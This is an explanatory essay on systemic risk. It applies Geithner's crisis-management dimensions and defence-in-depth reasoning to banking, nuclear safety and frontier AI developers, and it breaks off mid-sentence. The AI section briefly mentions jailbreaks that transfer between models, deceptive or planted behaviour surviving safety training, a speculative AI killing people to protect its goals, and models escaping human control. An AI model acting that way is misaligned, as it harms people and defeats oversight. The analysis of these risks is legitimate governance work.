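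The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* also partly blamed Silicon Valley Bank's failure on looser rules for mid-sized banks, which the Federal Reserve adopted in 2019 after Congress passed a law to lighten regulation. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* instead blamed inflation and the Federal Reserve's rate rises. Higher rates cannot be the whole explanation, because they hit every bank with long-term bonds and nearly all of those banks survived. Looser rules may not fully explain the failure either, since the Federal Reserve conceded that stricter ones might not have prevented it. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) emphasised the bank's concentration of customers and uninsured deposits, and its growth without adequate controls.

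### A run that took two days

On Wednesday, March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion from investors. Depositors took this as a sign of distress and withdrew more than $40 billion on Thursday. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday. Its deposits had been about $175 billion at the end of 2022 (Congressional Research Service, 2023), so it stood to lose about four fifths of that amount in two days. Many depositors knew each other through a small network of investors, and social media seems to have spread the alarm. California's regulator closed the bank on Friday morning.

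Ordinary containment helped little. Deposit insurance covered only 6 percent of the bank's deposits, and the bank did not have enough cash or collateral to pay the rest. The Federal Reserve also could not easily cut interest rates to help other banks. Its rate was above 4.5 percent, which would count as ample room to cut in Romer and Romer's study, but inflation was high, and the Fed raised rates again on March 22.

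The authorities invoked the systemic risk exception on Sunday, March 12, and the FDIC moved all of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits into a temporary bank set up to keep the business running. That Sunday the Federal Reserve also created the Bank Term Funding Program. As MUFG's *A Closer Look at Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) explains, it offered banks loans of up to a year and valued the bonds they put up as collateral at par, or face value, whatever their market price. If a bond with a face value of $100 would sell for only $85, a central bank would normally lend less than $85 against it, but this programme lent $100. Banks could therefore pay depositors without selling bonds at a loss, the step that had started the run on Silicon Valley Bank.

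This was more generous than Bagehot's rule, because the loan could exceed the collateral's market value. The risk was limited, since government-backed bonds pay their full face value at maturity and the Treasury offered $25 billion to cover losses. The programme also met the Dodd-Frank Act's conditions for emergency lending.

### Were the narrowed powers enough?

Both episodes can be read as evidence against Geithner's view. The limits on emergency lending did not noticeably delay the Federal Reserve in 2020 or 2023. The Treasury quickly approved the Fed's programmes, and the requirement to lend to a broad class of firms was no obstacle because the need for help was widespread. In 2023, officials protected depositors within a weekend and without new legislation.

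But the authorities relied on measures outside the normal rules. In 2020 Congress had to add money and temporarily lift restrictions it had imposed after 2008. In 2023 the authorities needed the systemic risk exception, and they used it only for banks that had already failed. The FDIC would have needed authorisation from Congress to guarantee debts across all the banks still open. The rescue may also have encouraged large depositors to be less careful in future.

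The evidence on lending goes against Geithner's fears, at least where the Federal Reserve and the Treasury agreed. His concern about guarantees has more support, because Congress thought it necessary to restore them in 2020. Nobody used them, though, so it is impossible to say whether the country needed them or whether their existence helped calm investors. Neither episode tested his concern about capital, because the government did not have to put public money into the largest banks.

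The help also depended on Congress being willing to act at the time. Geithner had said, in the discussion printed by Chicago Booth, that the political will to rebuild emergency powers is hard to find "in peacetime". The restored guarantees expired at the end of 2020, and Congress took back $429 billion of the money it had provided, so a future government would have to ask Congress for both again.

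### How the Bank of England assesses resilience

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which is responsible for the stability of the British financial system, focused on banks when it began in 2013. It now pays much more attention to funds and markets. In September 2022, the prices of British government bonds fell sharply, and pension funds that had borrowed against these bonds had to sell them to meet demands for collateral. Their sales pushed prices down further, until the Bank bought £19.3 billion of bonds.

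Bush and colleagues recommend studying the whole path from a shock to the households and companies that lose a service, such as payments or credit. Bank staff would map the links in the system and attach indicators to its weak points to show how large each vulnerability is. No single model covers the whole path, so staff would combine models of its parts with data and information from firms.

One of their tools is the system-wide exploratory scenario, in which the Bank asks many financial firms how they would respond to the same hypothetical shock. A fund's otherwise sensible plan to sell bonds may be useless if every other fund plans to sell the same bonds that day, and a test of one firm at a time would miss this. The exercise depends on firms predicting their own behaviour correctly, so Bush and colleagues want the Bank to build models that would make it less dependent on the firms' answers.

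They also want the Bank to compare measures taken before a crisis, such as capital buffers, with interventions afterwards, such as buying bonds. Scenarios can indicate how much damage a buffer would prevent in a crisis, but not what it costs the economy in ordinary years, and the committee is not allowed to act in ways that it expects to harm long-term growth. The law does not define financial stability precisely, so it is also hard to say how much protection is enough. Bush and colleagues suggest defining stability by the services that must keep working. They took the institutional framework as given, so they considered how the Bank should choose among its tools, not whether the law provides enough of them.

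## How the three dimensions combine into one risk

A government deciding whether to fund larger buffers or better emergency plans needs a way to compare them. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) offers a simple one. It argues that most harmful events, including unprecedented ones, pose almost no danger to humanity as a whole because a threat has to get past three layers of defence to cause extinction. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from happening, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive a global catastrophe and rebuild.

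### Multiplying the layers

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability that a given risk causes extinction within some period, such as by 2100, as a product:

p = c·g·e

Here c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that such a catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe leads to human extinction. Because g and e are conditional on the earlier layers having failed, the formula is correct whether or not the layers are independent. If any factor is close to zero, p is too, so the most dangerous risks are those with a real chance of getting past every layer.

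Halving any one factor halves p. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore compare layers by asking how many times the available money could halve each factor, instead of how many percentage points it could remove. Suppose c is 0.10, g is 0.20 and e is 0.25, so that p is 0.005. Taking five percentage points off c halves it, and p falls to 0.0025. Taking the same five points off e reduces it only to 0.20, and p falls to 0.004.

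The rule usually counts against spending on a layer that is almost certain to fail. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, people can do little to stop the damage from becoming global, so g is close to 1 and halving it would be extremely hard. Money would do more good if spent on finding and deflecting asteroids, which lowers c, or on securing food supplies for the years after an impact, which lowers e.

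Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spreading a large budget over all three layers when each has a decent chance of stopping a risk. The first improvements to a layer are usually the cheapest. Once a government has made them, halving that layer's chance of failure again costs more than halving another layer's for the first time, so the next share of the money should go to another layer. A small budget may run out before that point, in which case it should all go to one layer. The argument doesn't determine how large each share should be, because that depends on costs that nobody has measured well.

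### Whether anyone gets the chance to respond

How the damage grows largely determines g. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sort risks by how much damage they do before anyone can respond and by the largest single increase in damage after that.

A **large risk** is already global by the time people can first react. An asteroid impact is the standard example. Anything that limits the damage has to be in place beforehand, so emergency powers do little to keep the damage from becoming global.

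A **leverage risk** starts small and becomes huge in a few big steps. Such steps are most common in technology and institutions designed to concentrate power or control. For example, a few people in a chain of command can start a nuclear war, and an attack on a weak point in global infrastructure could do damage far beyond that point. A natural event can also set off such a system, as the 2011 tsunami did at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. There are few chances to intervene, but blocking a single step may stop most of the damage. Planners who know where the steps are can prepare a response for each one.

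A **cascading risk** grows through many moderate steps, as an epidemic does. People have more opportunities to respond to it, and an early response helps much more than a late one. Slowing the spread also helps if another measure can eventually stop it.

A cascade can take those opportunities away. People may not recognise the danger, as with a disease that spreads for weeks before anyone has symptoms. The cascade may also destroy the trust or communications that people need to cooperate, or it may move too fast for them to respond. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention sudden jumps in share prices driven by trading programs as a possible case of extreme speed, although they add that Braun and colleagues (2018) traced most such jumps to single large orders. How fast is too fast depends on the responders. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise them to detect damage early, keep plans that they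 can carry out quickly, and make sure that the disaster cannot disable those plans. For instance, a plan for a power cut should not exist only on a computer.

By this classification, a bank run is a cascading risk, because each withdrawal gives other depositors a reason to withdraw too. The run on Silicon Valley Bank was too fast for its supervisors to stop, but the authorities had a weekend to protect other banks.

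Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also classify a speculative AI scenario in which a system rapidly improves itself and kills people to keep them from interfering with its goals. The scenario is a leverage risk if a single algorithmic breakthrough sets it off, and a fast cascade if the improvement comes in many quick steps. They expect automation to create more opportunities for cascades, since larger systems will operate without a person involved in each step.

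The origin of a risk also matters, mainly because different origins call for different kinds of prevention. A nuclear war could start by accident, because of a faulty warning system, or on purpose, when one side in an escalating conventional war decides to use nuclear weapons. Better engineering would help prevent an accidental war, while diplomacy would help prevent a deliberate one, although both would grow by leverage once the missiles were launched.

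### How the layers differ from Geithner's dimensions

The three layers follow a disaster from beginning to end, while Geithner's dimensions are kinds of protection: a sound structure, the capacity to absorb trouble, and the authority to take exceptional measures. The two schemes overlap but do not match one to one.

Underlying fragility affects both c and g. A bank with little capital is more likely to fail, and its failure is more likely to hurt the banks that lent to it. Raising its capital therefore strengthens prevention and limits the spread.

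The response layer combines loss containment with freedom to respond. A sprinkler and a fire brigade's right to break down a locked door both reduce g because they keep a fire from spreading. But a city whose fire brigade lacks that right cannot make up for it by buying more fire engines. Geithner's main complaint was about a missing power of this kind, which a single figure for g would not show.

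The resilience layer, which concerns whether any people survive and can rebuild, has no close counterpart in Geithner's questions. An economy always continues in some form after a financial crisis, so Geithner asked how deep the damage would be. The extinction formula has only one final outcome, so it does not distinguish a bad recession from a mild one.

Both schemes treat the response as something people largely build in advance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count preparation before a disaster as part of the response layer if it limits the damage. Geithner likewise thought that choices made before a crisis would greatly affect how much economic damage it did.

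Geithner's dimensions can still be multiplied together if the factors are redefined. The first becomes the chance that a failure begins in a given year, the second the chance that it outgrows ordinary containment, and the third the chance that emergency measures then fail too. This is a simplification, because a fragile structure raises both the first and second factors.

### Fewer failures, more catastrophes

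This example uses invented numbers to compare a system that fails fairly often but handles its failures well with one that rarely fails but handles them badly.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a failure begins in a year | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Chance that it outgrows containment | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Chance that emergency measures then fail | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Chance of a catastrophe in a year | 0.005 | 0.01 |
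| Failures expected in 1,000 years | 100 | 40 |
| Failures that outgrow containment | 20 | 20 |
| Catastrophes | 5 | 10 |

System B has 60 percent fewer failures than system A but twice as many catastrophes. Its better prevention exactly offsets its weaker containment, so 20 failures escape containment in each system. The whole difference in catastrophes comes from the emergency measures, which fail twice as often in B. In 2016, Geithner judged American finance safer in a modest crisis but more exposed in an extreme one, which amounts to a move from something like A towards something like B.

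A short record would mislead anyone choosing between A and B. Over ten years, B has about a 66 percent chance of having no failures, compared with 35 percent for A, but B's chance of a catastrophe is nearly 10 percent, compared with about 5 percent for A. To match A's risk of catastrophe through prevention alone, B would have to reduce its yearly chance of failure to 0.02, a fifth of A's.

Whether B is worse overall depends on how much harm a catastrophe does. Suppose a contained failure does 1 unit of harm and a failure stopped by emergency measures does 10. Over 1,000 years, the failures that stop short of catastrophe do 230 units of harm in A and 120 in B. B does 110 units less harm through these failures but has five more catastrophes, so it is worse if each catastrophe does more than 22 units of harm. A financial crisis like that of 2008 easily does more harm than 22 ordinary bank failures.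 For a website whose worst outage lasts an afternoon, B might be the better choice.

In practice, the third factor is the hardest to estimate. In both of these systems, emergency measures are tested about once in fifty years, so officials could work a whole career without learning whether theirs fail a quarter or half of the time.

### When one condition weakens every layer

Organisations often know each safeguard's average failure rate but not its failure rate when the others have failed. Multiplying the average rates is safe only if the safeguards are independent.

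Take another invented system with three layers. In nine years out of ten, each layer fails with probability 0.1. In the tenth year, some common cause, such as a recession or a shortage of staff, raises that probability to 0.6 for every layer. Within any one year, the layers fail independently of each other. The true yearly risk that all three fail is

0.9 × 0.1³ + 0.1 × 0.6³ = 0.0009 + 0.0216 = 0.0225

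Averaged over all years, each layer fails with probability 0.15. Multiplying the averages gives 0.15³, or about 0.0034, which underestimates the risk by a factor of nearly seven.

The formula with conditional probabilities still gives the right answer. The first layer fails with probability 0.15. When it does, the chance of a bad year is 40 percent, so the second layer also fails with probability 0.30. If both have failed, the chance of a bad year is 80 percent, and the third layer fails with probability 0.50. The probability that all three fail is therefore 0.15 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.0225.

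Bad years make up only a tenth of all years but account for 96 percent of the risk. Halving one layer's failure rate in ordinary years would lower the total risk from 0.0225 to 0.0221, while making bad years half as frequent would lower it to 0.0118. An inspector who tested the safeguards only in ordinary years would find each one fairly reliable and miss almost all of the risk.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "risk factors" for conditions that weaken several layers, even if those conditions could never cause extinction themselves. A regional war, for example, may make governments less able to cooperate against a pandemic. They acknowledge that their analysis leaves out interactions between the layers. A measure in one layer can harm another, as when travel restrictions slow an epidemic but delay research on a treatment. They leave open whether it is better for a government to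 work on particular risks or on the conditions behind many of them.

They also give a real case, the 1977 accident on Tenerife, which is the deadliest in aviation history. A terrorist attack at another airport had forced planes to divert to Tenerife, and the airport there became so crowded that it could not keep taxiing planes on separate routes from those taking off. This removed one of the airport's main protections, and two planes collided on the runway.

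Nuclear engineers had studied common causes long before the Fukushima disaster. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), warned that a fire, flood or earthquake could both cause an accident and disable the equipment for dealing with it. In 2011, according to the IAEA's *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi*, the plant's structure withstood the earthquake, but the tsunami flooded the emergency diesel generators. The backup batteries had limited capacity, and some of them flooded too. Three reactors melted down despite the earlier warning.

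The IAEA group also favored independent layers because people can check their reliability. Three independent layers that each fail one time in ten together fail one time in a thousand. Engineers can observe a failure rate of one in ten through ordinary experience. A single layer would have to be reliable to one in a thousand, and nobody could confirm this without thousands of trials. The group also listed common causes of failure, software reliability and the quality of safety culture as hard to include in a probability model. It wanted designers to limit such effects directly, for instance by keeping backup equipment in separate places and using different kinds of equipment for the same job, so that one flood or manufacturing defect cannot disable all of it.

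After Fukushima, the IAEA kept the principle of layered defence but called for more independence between the layers and better ways to limit an accident, according to SONE's *IAEA Fukushima Report*.

Counting barriers can also exaggerate the number of layers. Three fences around a nuclear site, for example, all fail together if guards don't come. A fence only delays an intruder and an alarm only detects one, so both are useless without that response, as *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* points out.

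### How other fields divide the problem

Several fields separate prevention from what comes after it, each in its own way. Nuclear safety has one of the most detailed schemes, with five levels. The first is careful design and construction, which makes faults rare. The second is control systems that correct the faults that do occur. The third is safety systems that handle accidents the designers planned for. The fourth covers more severe accidents, and the fifth covers emergency action outside the plant, such as evacuation.

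The first nuclear plants generally had only the first three levels. The industry added the other two after studying severe accidents, including Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. The IAEA still uses the five levels in its *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) and is adapting the principle to smaller reactors in its *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024).

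In Geithner's terms, the first level reduces fragility, the second and third contain losses, and the fourth comes close to freedom to respond. At that level, operators may use equipment for purposes its designers never intended, for example by cooling a reactor with any fresh water they can find. This freedom is more about improvising under pressure than about legal authority, although operators need training and an emergency plan to improvise well.

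Nuclear safety departs from the halving rule, which gives no layer priority. The IAEA group put prevention first because a plant behaves less predictably once it has left its normal state. The two approaches are compatible if prevention is usually the cheaper or more certain way to halve the risk, which is plausible for a reactor but may not hold elsewhere.

The group also refused to let one level make up for another. Under its principles, a plant missing one element of its defences should not keep running just because the others still work, and good accident management does not excuse poor design. Multiplying probabilities, by contrast, always allows a strong layer to offset a weak one. The stricter approach makes sense for people who do not trust their estimates, because if the true conditional probabilities are worse than estimated, a plant that relies on one very strong layer may have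 much less protection than calculated.

Safety engineers in the oil, chemical and other industries use a **bow-tie diagram**, which has a single event in the middle, such as a gas leak. Lines run from the event's possible causes on the left, through the event, to its possible consequences on the right. Engineers draw preventive barriers, such as corrosion checks, across the lines on the left, and barriers that limit harm, such as gas alarms, across those on the right. The diagram makes a missing barrier easy to see, but it also makes the barriers look independent. It may not show, for example, that a power cut would disable half of them.

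William Haddon, a physician who became the US government's first head of road safety, devised the **Haddon matrix** around 1970 to study injuries. Its rows are the periods before, during and after an event, and its columns are usually the person, the thing that causes the injury, and the physical and social surroundings. For a car crash, good brakes belong in the first row, seat belts in the second, and a quick ambulance in the third. The matrix drew attention to the second and third rows when road safety campaigns mostly urged drivers to be careful. It works well for injuries, where one crash seldom causes another, but it does not account for contagion.

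Taylor (2009), in *Managing Systemic Risks*, listed six things governments can do about systemic risk in finance: make the system more robust, watch for rising risk, act when they see it, supervise the most important firms closely, wind those firms down in an orderly way if they fail, and manage a full crisis. Taylor compared these measures to the brakes on a car, which do not prevent every accident but are worth having if they prevent one.

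Taylor's list includes monitoring as a separate item, while Geithner's questions do not. Officials can watch a few large firms or many firms, and a few indicators or many. Watching a few large firms takes few resources, but Taylor noted that many crises start at the edges of the financial system, as the 2008 crisis did among mortgage brokers. Watching everything takes more resources but is more likely to reveal a new kind of trouble. Officials will still raise some false alarms and miss some real dangers.

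When officials do see danger, they can publish their evidence, put pressure on firms, or raise capital requirements. Taylor pointed out that an automatic rule protects them from politicians who don't want a boom to end, while discretion lets them adapt to new products. He classed these steps as reactive, although they come before any firm has failed. Ordinary tools can therefore work between the first warning and the first failure, a period that a scheme with only "before" and "after" tends to overlook.

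| Framework | What it separates | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear defence in depth | Five levels, from sound design to evacuation | Spread from one plant to others, and accidents too fast for operators to manage |
| Bow-tie diagram | Barriers before and after one central event | Common causes, unless someone adds them, and the speed of events |
| Haddon matrix | Time before, during and after an injury, and what could be changed at each time | Probabilities, and spread from one event to the next |
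| Taylor's list for finance | Six tasks for governments, including monitoring | Whether governments have the legal power and money for each task |

All four assume that if a tool exists, somebody is allowed to use it, and none treats permission to act as a separate question. The assumption is reasonable for a seat belt or a sprinkler, but it was false for the Treasury in September 2008, when it did not yet have the power to put capital into banks.

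### Should governments treat financial crises like disasters?

In *Don't Call It a Failure* (2024), legal scholar Giuliano Castellano argues that governments should manage financial crises the way they manage floods and epidemics. Regulators tend to treat a crisis as a departure from the natural stability of markets and to write new rules after each one, whereas disaster planners assume that another disaster will come. In the planners' model, risk rises with exposure to a hazard and with the vulnerability of the people exposed, and falls with their preparedness and capacity to respond.

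The model shifts attention from the trigger to the system it hits. An earthquake is natural, but whether it becomes a disaster depends on how people built their houses. Similarly, losses of $100 billion to $200 billion on subprime mortgage products grew into trillions in 2008 because of how the financial system was connected. A planner who accepts this will worry less about predicting the next trigger and more about whether the system can absorb it.

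The Sendai Framework, which United Nations members adopted in 2015, is an international blueprint for disaster planning. It covers all kinds of hazards and sets priorities for before, during and after a disaster. Castellano finds nothing similar in finance and proposes four phases. Between crises, regulators would look for weaknesses and reduce them. When warning signs appeared, they would prepare, and in a crisis they would carry out plans in which every bank already had a role. In the final phase, recovery, they would withdraw the emergency measures and repair the weaknesses that the crisis had exposed. Geithner's three questions leave out recovery, which largely determines how fragile the system is before the next crisis.

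Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, has proposed one form of such preparation. Banks would have to hold enough cash, or collateral already lodged with the central bank, to cover all their deposits and short-term debt. A bank facing a run could then borrow what it needed straight away, which would turn much of today's emergency lending into routine containment. Castellano notes that the proposal would also require a drastic change in how banks do business.

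Castellano's account raises a problem for any product of fixed probabilities, because people in a financial system react to rules, to each other and to their own recent experience. Lending and risk-taking grow when risk seems low, as they did in the years before 2008, so a quiet decade that lowers the estimate of the first factor may also be raising the other two. Banks' models can hide this, because a common type treats a system-wide crisis as unaffected by the bank's own choices. The product can compare two systems at one moment, but it cannot predict how people will behave after a regulator changes one of the factors.

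The comparison with disasters is weaker on freedom to respond. Castellano's main example is Credit Suisse, a large Swiss bank that nearly collapsed in March 2023. Switzerland had rules and plans for winding down such a bank but set them aside. The government passed an emergency ordinance, and the authorities arranged for a rival, UBS, to take over Credit Suisse, supported by a central bank credit line of more than $110 billion. Holders of one type of bond lost over $18 billion, while shareholders, who would normally lose everything first, received UBS shares worth $3.25 billion.

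Castellano sees this as evidence that finance lacks a plan that governments will follow in a crisis. Geithner would probably have seen a government using the freedom he wanted for the United States. The case fits both readings, because the takeover prevented a disorderly collapse but also showed investors that the written order of losses may not hold. A more detailed plan might have spared the bondholders that surprise, though Switzerland already had a detailed plan and its officials judged during the crisis that following it was too dangerous.

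## The underlying fragility of frontier AI developers

Geithner asked his three questions about banks and governments. The table below applies them to AI developers, which no earlier author appears to have done. The closest precedent is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, which cites the 2008 crisis, Chernobyl and Fukushima to argue that AI governance needs a serious plan for when prevention fails.

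| Dimension | Finance | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying fragility | Short-term debts that creditors can call in at once, and too little capital to absorb losses | Weaknesses that many models share, common suppliers, powerful models in use before release, and pressure to keep up with competitors |
| Loss containment | Room for the government to spend and for the central bank to cut interest rates | Detection of failures, standing limits on what models can do, and the capacity to recover |
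| Freedom to respond | Emergency powers to lend, guarantee debts and add capital | The authority, tools and practical room to withdraw a model or shut it down |

A developer can go bankrupt like any other company, but failures of its models matter most here. A model might attack outside systems, for example, or criminals might steal it or trick it into helping them.

### Weaknesses that developers share

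Banks that own the same assets can fail together, and AI developers may have similar overlaps. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) lists several links between them: similar model designs, overlapping training data, the same cloud providers, software tools and safety tests, and staff who move between companies. Developers can also share outside testers, and four have used the same contractor.

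These links could cause different kinds of trouble. Mehta's example is a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. Someone discovers it against one developer's system, and it also works on similar systems elsewhere before any of the companies has finished reviewing the problem. A safety test with a blind spot would let the same flaw through at every developer that relies on it. An outage at a shared cloud provider would mostly interrupt services, while a break-in there could expose several companies' models at once.

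In a commentary on interest.co.nz, Mendonca and Baily compare the AI industry with finance before 2008. Both have a few dominant companies with deep ties, they write, and AI also has critical infrastructure that runs through single points of failure. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, has a related worry about the customers of such companies. In a letter quoted in the blog post *AI Is Now a Financial Stability Problem*, the board warned that frontier AI could change cyber risk enough to undermine confidence across markets, "especially due to highly concentrated third-party service providers".

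So far, the case for correlated failure rests on resemblance. Mehta does not measure the links he lists and acknowledges that the necessary measurements do not exist yet. Bank regulators needed decades of reporting before they could measure how banks were connected. Sharing also has benefits, since a fix for one model may work on others and common tests let outsiders compare developers.

For AI models used in financial markets, *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes an "AI Monoculture Index" that multiplies three estimates, one of which reflects how similar the models are. It also proposes stress tests in which many models face the same extreme signal. Regulators could try something similar with frontier models. Suppose 10 percent of the jailbreaks in a test set work against each of two models. If the models' weaknesses were independent, about 1 percent of the jailbreaks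 would work against both. If nearly 10 percent work against both, the models have almost the same weakness.

### Models in use before release

Developers often use a new model internally for research, testing and programming before they sell it, so the most capable models may already be in use when outsiders know little about them. Mehta considers this internal use one of the least regulated parts of the industry, because most product rules take effect when a company releases a model. The European Union's AI Act places some duties on developers during development, but it largely does not cover tools that a company never intends to sell.

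California's SB 53 goes further, requiring large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers internal use, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Developers can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework, although it is not yet clear what counts as a violation.

A flaw in a model used only internally could still reach the company's customers. In an example of Mehta's, only about 400 researchers use a model, but it can write code into a system that feeds the company's products. Experiments have shown that deceptive or deliberately planted behaviour can survive safety training in some models, though Mehta cautions that nobody has established whether this holds for the models that companies deploy.

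### Why competition weakens prevention

A developer bears only part of the cost of its failures. Suppose a failure would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion. A safeguard that lowers the yearly chance of that failure by one percentage point is worth $10 million a year to the developer and $100 million to society. If the safeguard costs $50 million a year, the developer has no financial reason to buy it.

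*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) derives a similar result for finance. In its model, firms whose failures can spread to one another invest too little in structural prevention, and the shortfall grows in proportion to how far failures spread. The result is theoretical, but AI developers have the same incentive to underinvest. Competition strengthens it, because a company that delays a model to test it may lose customers to one that doesn't.

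Several developers also judge their own risk against that of their competitors. One of Meta's thresholds applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. Google DeepMind's revised framework lets it consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 policy that it might lower the safeguards it required of itself if a rival developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

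Each of these judgments can be correct while the total risk keeps rising. If five companies each sell a model that helps attackers, withdrawing one model changes little, so every company can truthfully call its own contribution small. One company's weaker safeguards then become a reason for the others to weaken theirs, much as one bank's hurried sales push other banks to sell. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has defended flexibility on the grounds that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage if others go ahead anyway. Anthropic also said that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

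Some changes to frameworks are at least consistent with commercial pressure. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, included specific capability thresholds for cyber attacks in a draft of its framework. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds, and the final framework, published that August, omitted them. Stelling and colleagues caution that a revision like this may reflect learning, and that outsiders cannot tell whether it does unless the company explains the change.

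### Scoring the written policies

Stelling and colleagues judged how well twelve AI developers guard against failure by reading what they had promised in safety frameworks published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. The standard they used comes from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The organisation SaferAI produced both works, so the assessment is not an independent check on the standard.

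Campos and colleagues start from a risk tolerance, the most risk that a developer may accept. In US aviation, for instance, regulators allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. An AI developer might accept no more than a 10 percent chance per year that its model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer then pairs each dangerous level of capability with a minimum level of protection, meant to keep the remaining risk below the tolerance. If a model becomes good enough at finding software flaws, the developer might have to show that jailbreaks succeed less than 1 percent of the time. Few protections exist against the worst risks, so in practice a developer can control those risks mainly by limiting what its models can do.

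Stelling and colleagues turned this standard into 65 criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance (who makes decisions and who checks them). Each group counts for a quarter of the total score. Companies receive 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, with more credit for firm promises than for phrases such as "we may consider".

Criteria within a group have different weights. In the group for identifying risks, coverage of known risks counts for 40 percent, the search for unknown risks for 20 percent, and analysis of how harm could come about for 40 percent. OpenAI scored 63, 0 and 18 percent on these, so its score for the group is

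0.4 × 63 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 18 = 32.4

or 32 percent after rounding.

| Company | Governance | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 18% |
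| Amazon | 21% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 18% |
| Best of all twelve combined | 75% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 54% |

The last row shows the highest score any company achieved on each criterion. Its overall score is 54 percent, three times the median, so most companies could improve a good deal by copying one another.

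The same row helps identify weaknesses that all the developers share. It reaches 75 percent on governance, so at least one company has a fairly good answer for most of those criteria. It reaches only 10 percent on the search for unknown kinds of risk, where nine of the twelve companies score zero. No company scores above 10 percent on setting measurable targets for its safeguards against misuse, and none promises to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Measures to keep a model from escaping human control have a median score of 6 percent. Every developer could miss the same danger if none of their frameworks tells anyone to look for it.

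### What the scores cannot show

Stelling and colleagues read only the companies' frameworks, so a low score does not mean that a company's models are likely to fail. A careful company can score worse than a careless one if its document is less detailed. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the customary report on the model. Companies also get credit for having a threshold, even one too high to catch anything.

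Rankings depend on the criteria chosen. G42, an Emirati company, comes third largely because of its governance score. Without the governance criteria, it would average about 20 percent, behind Meta and Google DeepMind at about 23. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. Another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gives Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5, partly because it covers more than the frameworks.

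The scores also go out of date. Anthropic's score is for a policy it replaced in February 2026. The new version drops the company's promise to pause development unilaterally if safeguards are inadequate, a change Anthropic publicly explained at length.

The scores are most useful as a record of promises that outsiders can later check. Stelling and colleagues also published a reason for every score. But because they assessed each company separately, the scores don't measure how a failure at one developer would affect the others.

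### Adapting bank buffers to AI models

Bank regulators address both the weakness of single banks and the spread of trouble between them. Under Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis, a bank must hold capital in proportion to its assets, with each asset weighted by its risk. A risky business loan therefore requires more capital than a safe government bond. Large, closely connected banks need extra capital, and regulators can raise the requirement for all banks during a credit boom.

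Mehta proposes a similar system for models that developers use internally. A model that could do more harm would need a larger "buffer" of extra testing, independent audits and restrictions. This buffer can make a failure less likely or smaller but, unlike a bank's capital, cannot pay for one. He combines the buffer with a reporting system in which a government office passes warnings from developers and researchers to groups of experts.

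Three measures would determine the size of the buffer. Effective Compute-at-Risk, or ECAR, estimates how much damage a model m could do if it misbehaved:

ECAR(m) = C(m) · A(m) · R(m)

- C(m) is the effective computing power that went into training the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic.
- A(m) is the model's autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for the most autonomous system in the industry so far.
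- R(m) is the model's reach, also from 0 to 1. It reflects the share of users and connected systems that the model could affect, compared with the most widely deployed model.

Because the factors multiply, a powerful model in a sealed environment scores close to zero. But reach can grow quickly once someone connects the model to other systems. Mehta would therefore recalculate ECAR whenever that happens and set a minimum value of R for the most capable models.

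ECAR's relative scales can hide the kind of industry-wide change that a regulator most needs to see when assessing systemic risk. If every developer doubles the autonomy of its models, each model stays at the same distance from the leader and A does not change. ECAR would then register the change only if training compute rose at the same time. Mehta regards the moving scale as an advantage because it keeps up with the industry.

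Cumulative Red-Team Hours, or CRTH, measure how thoroughly people have tested a model by trying to make it misbehave:

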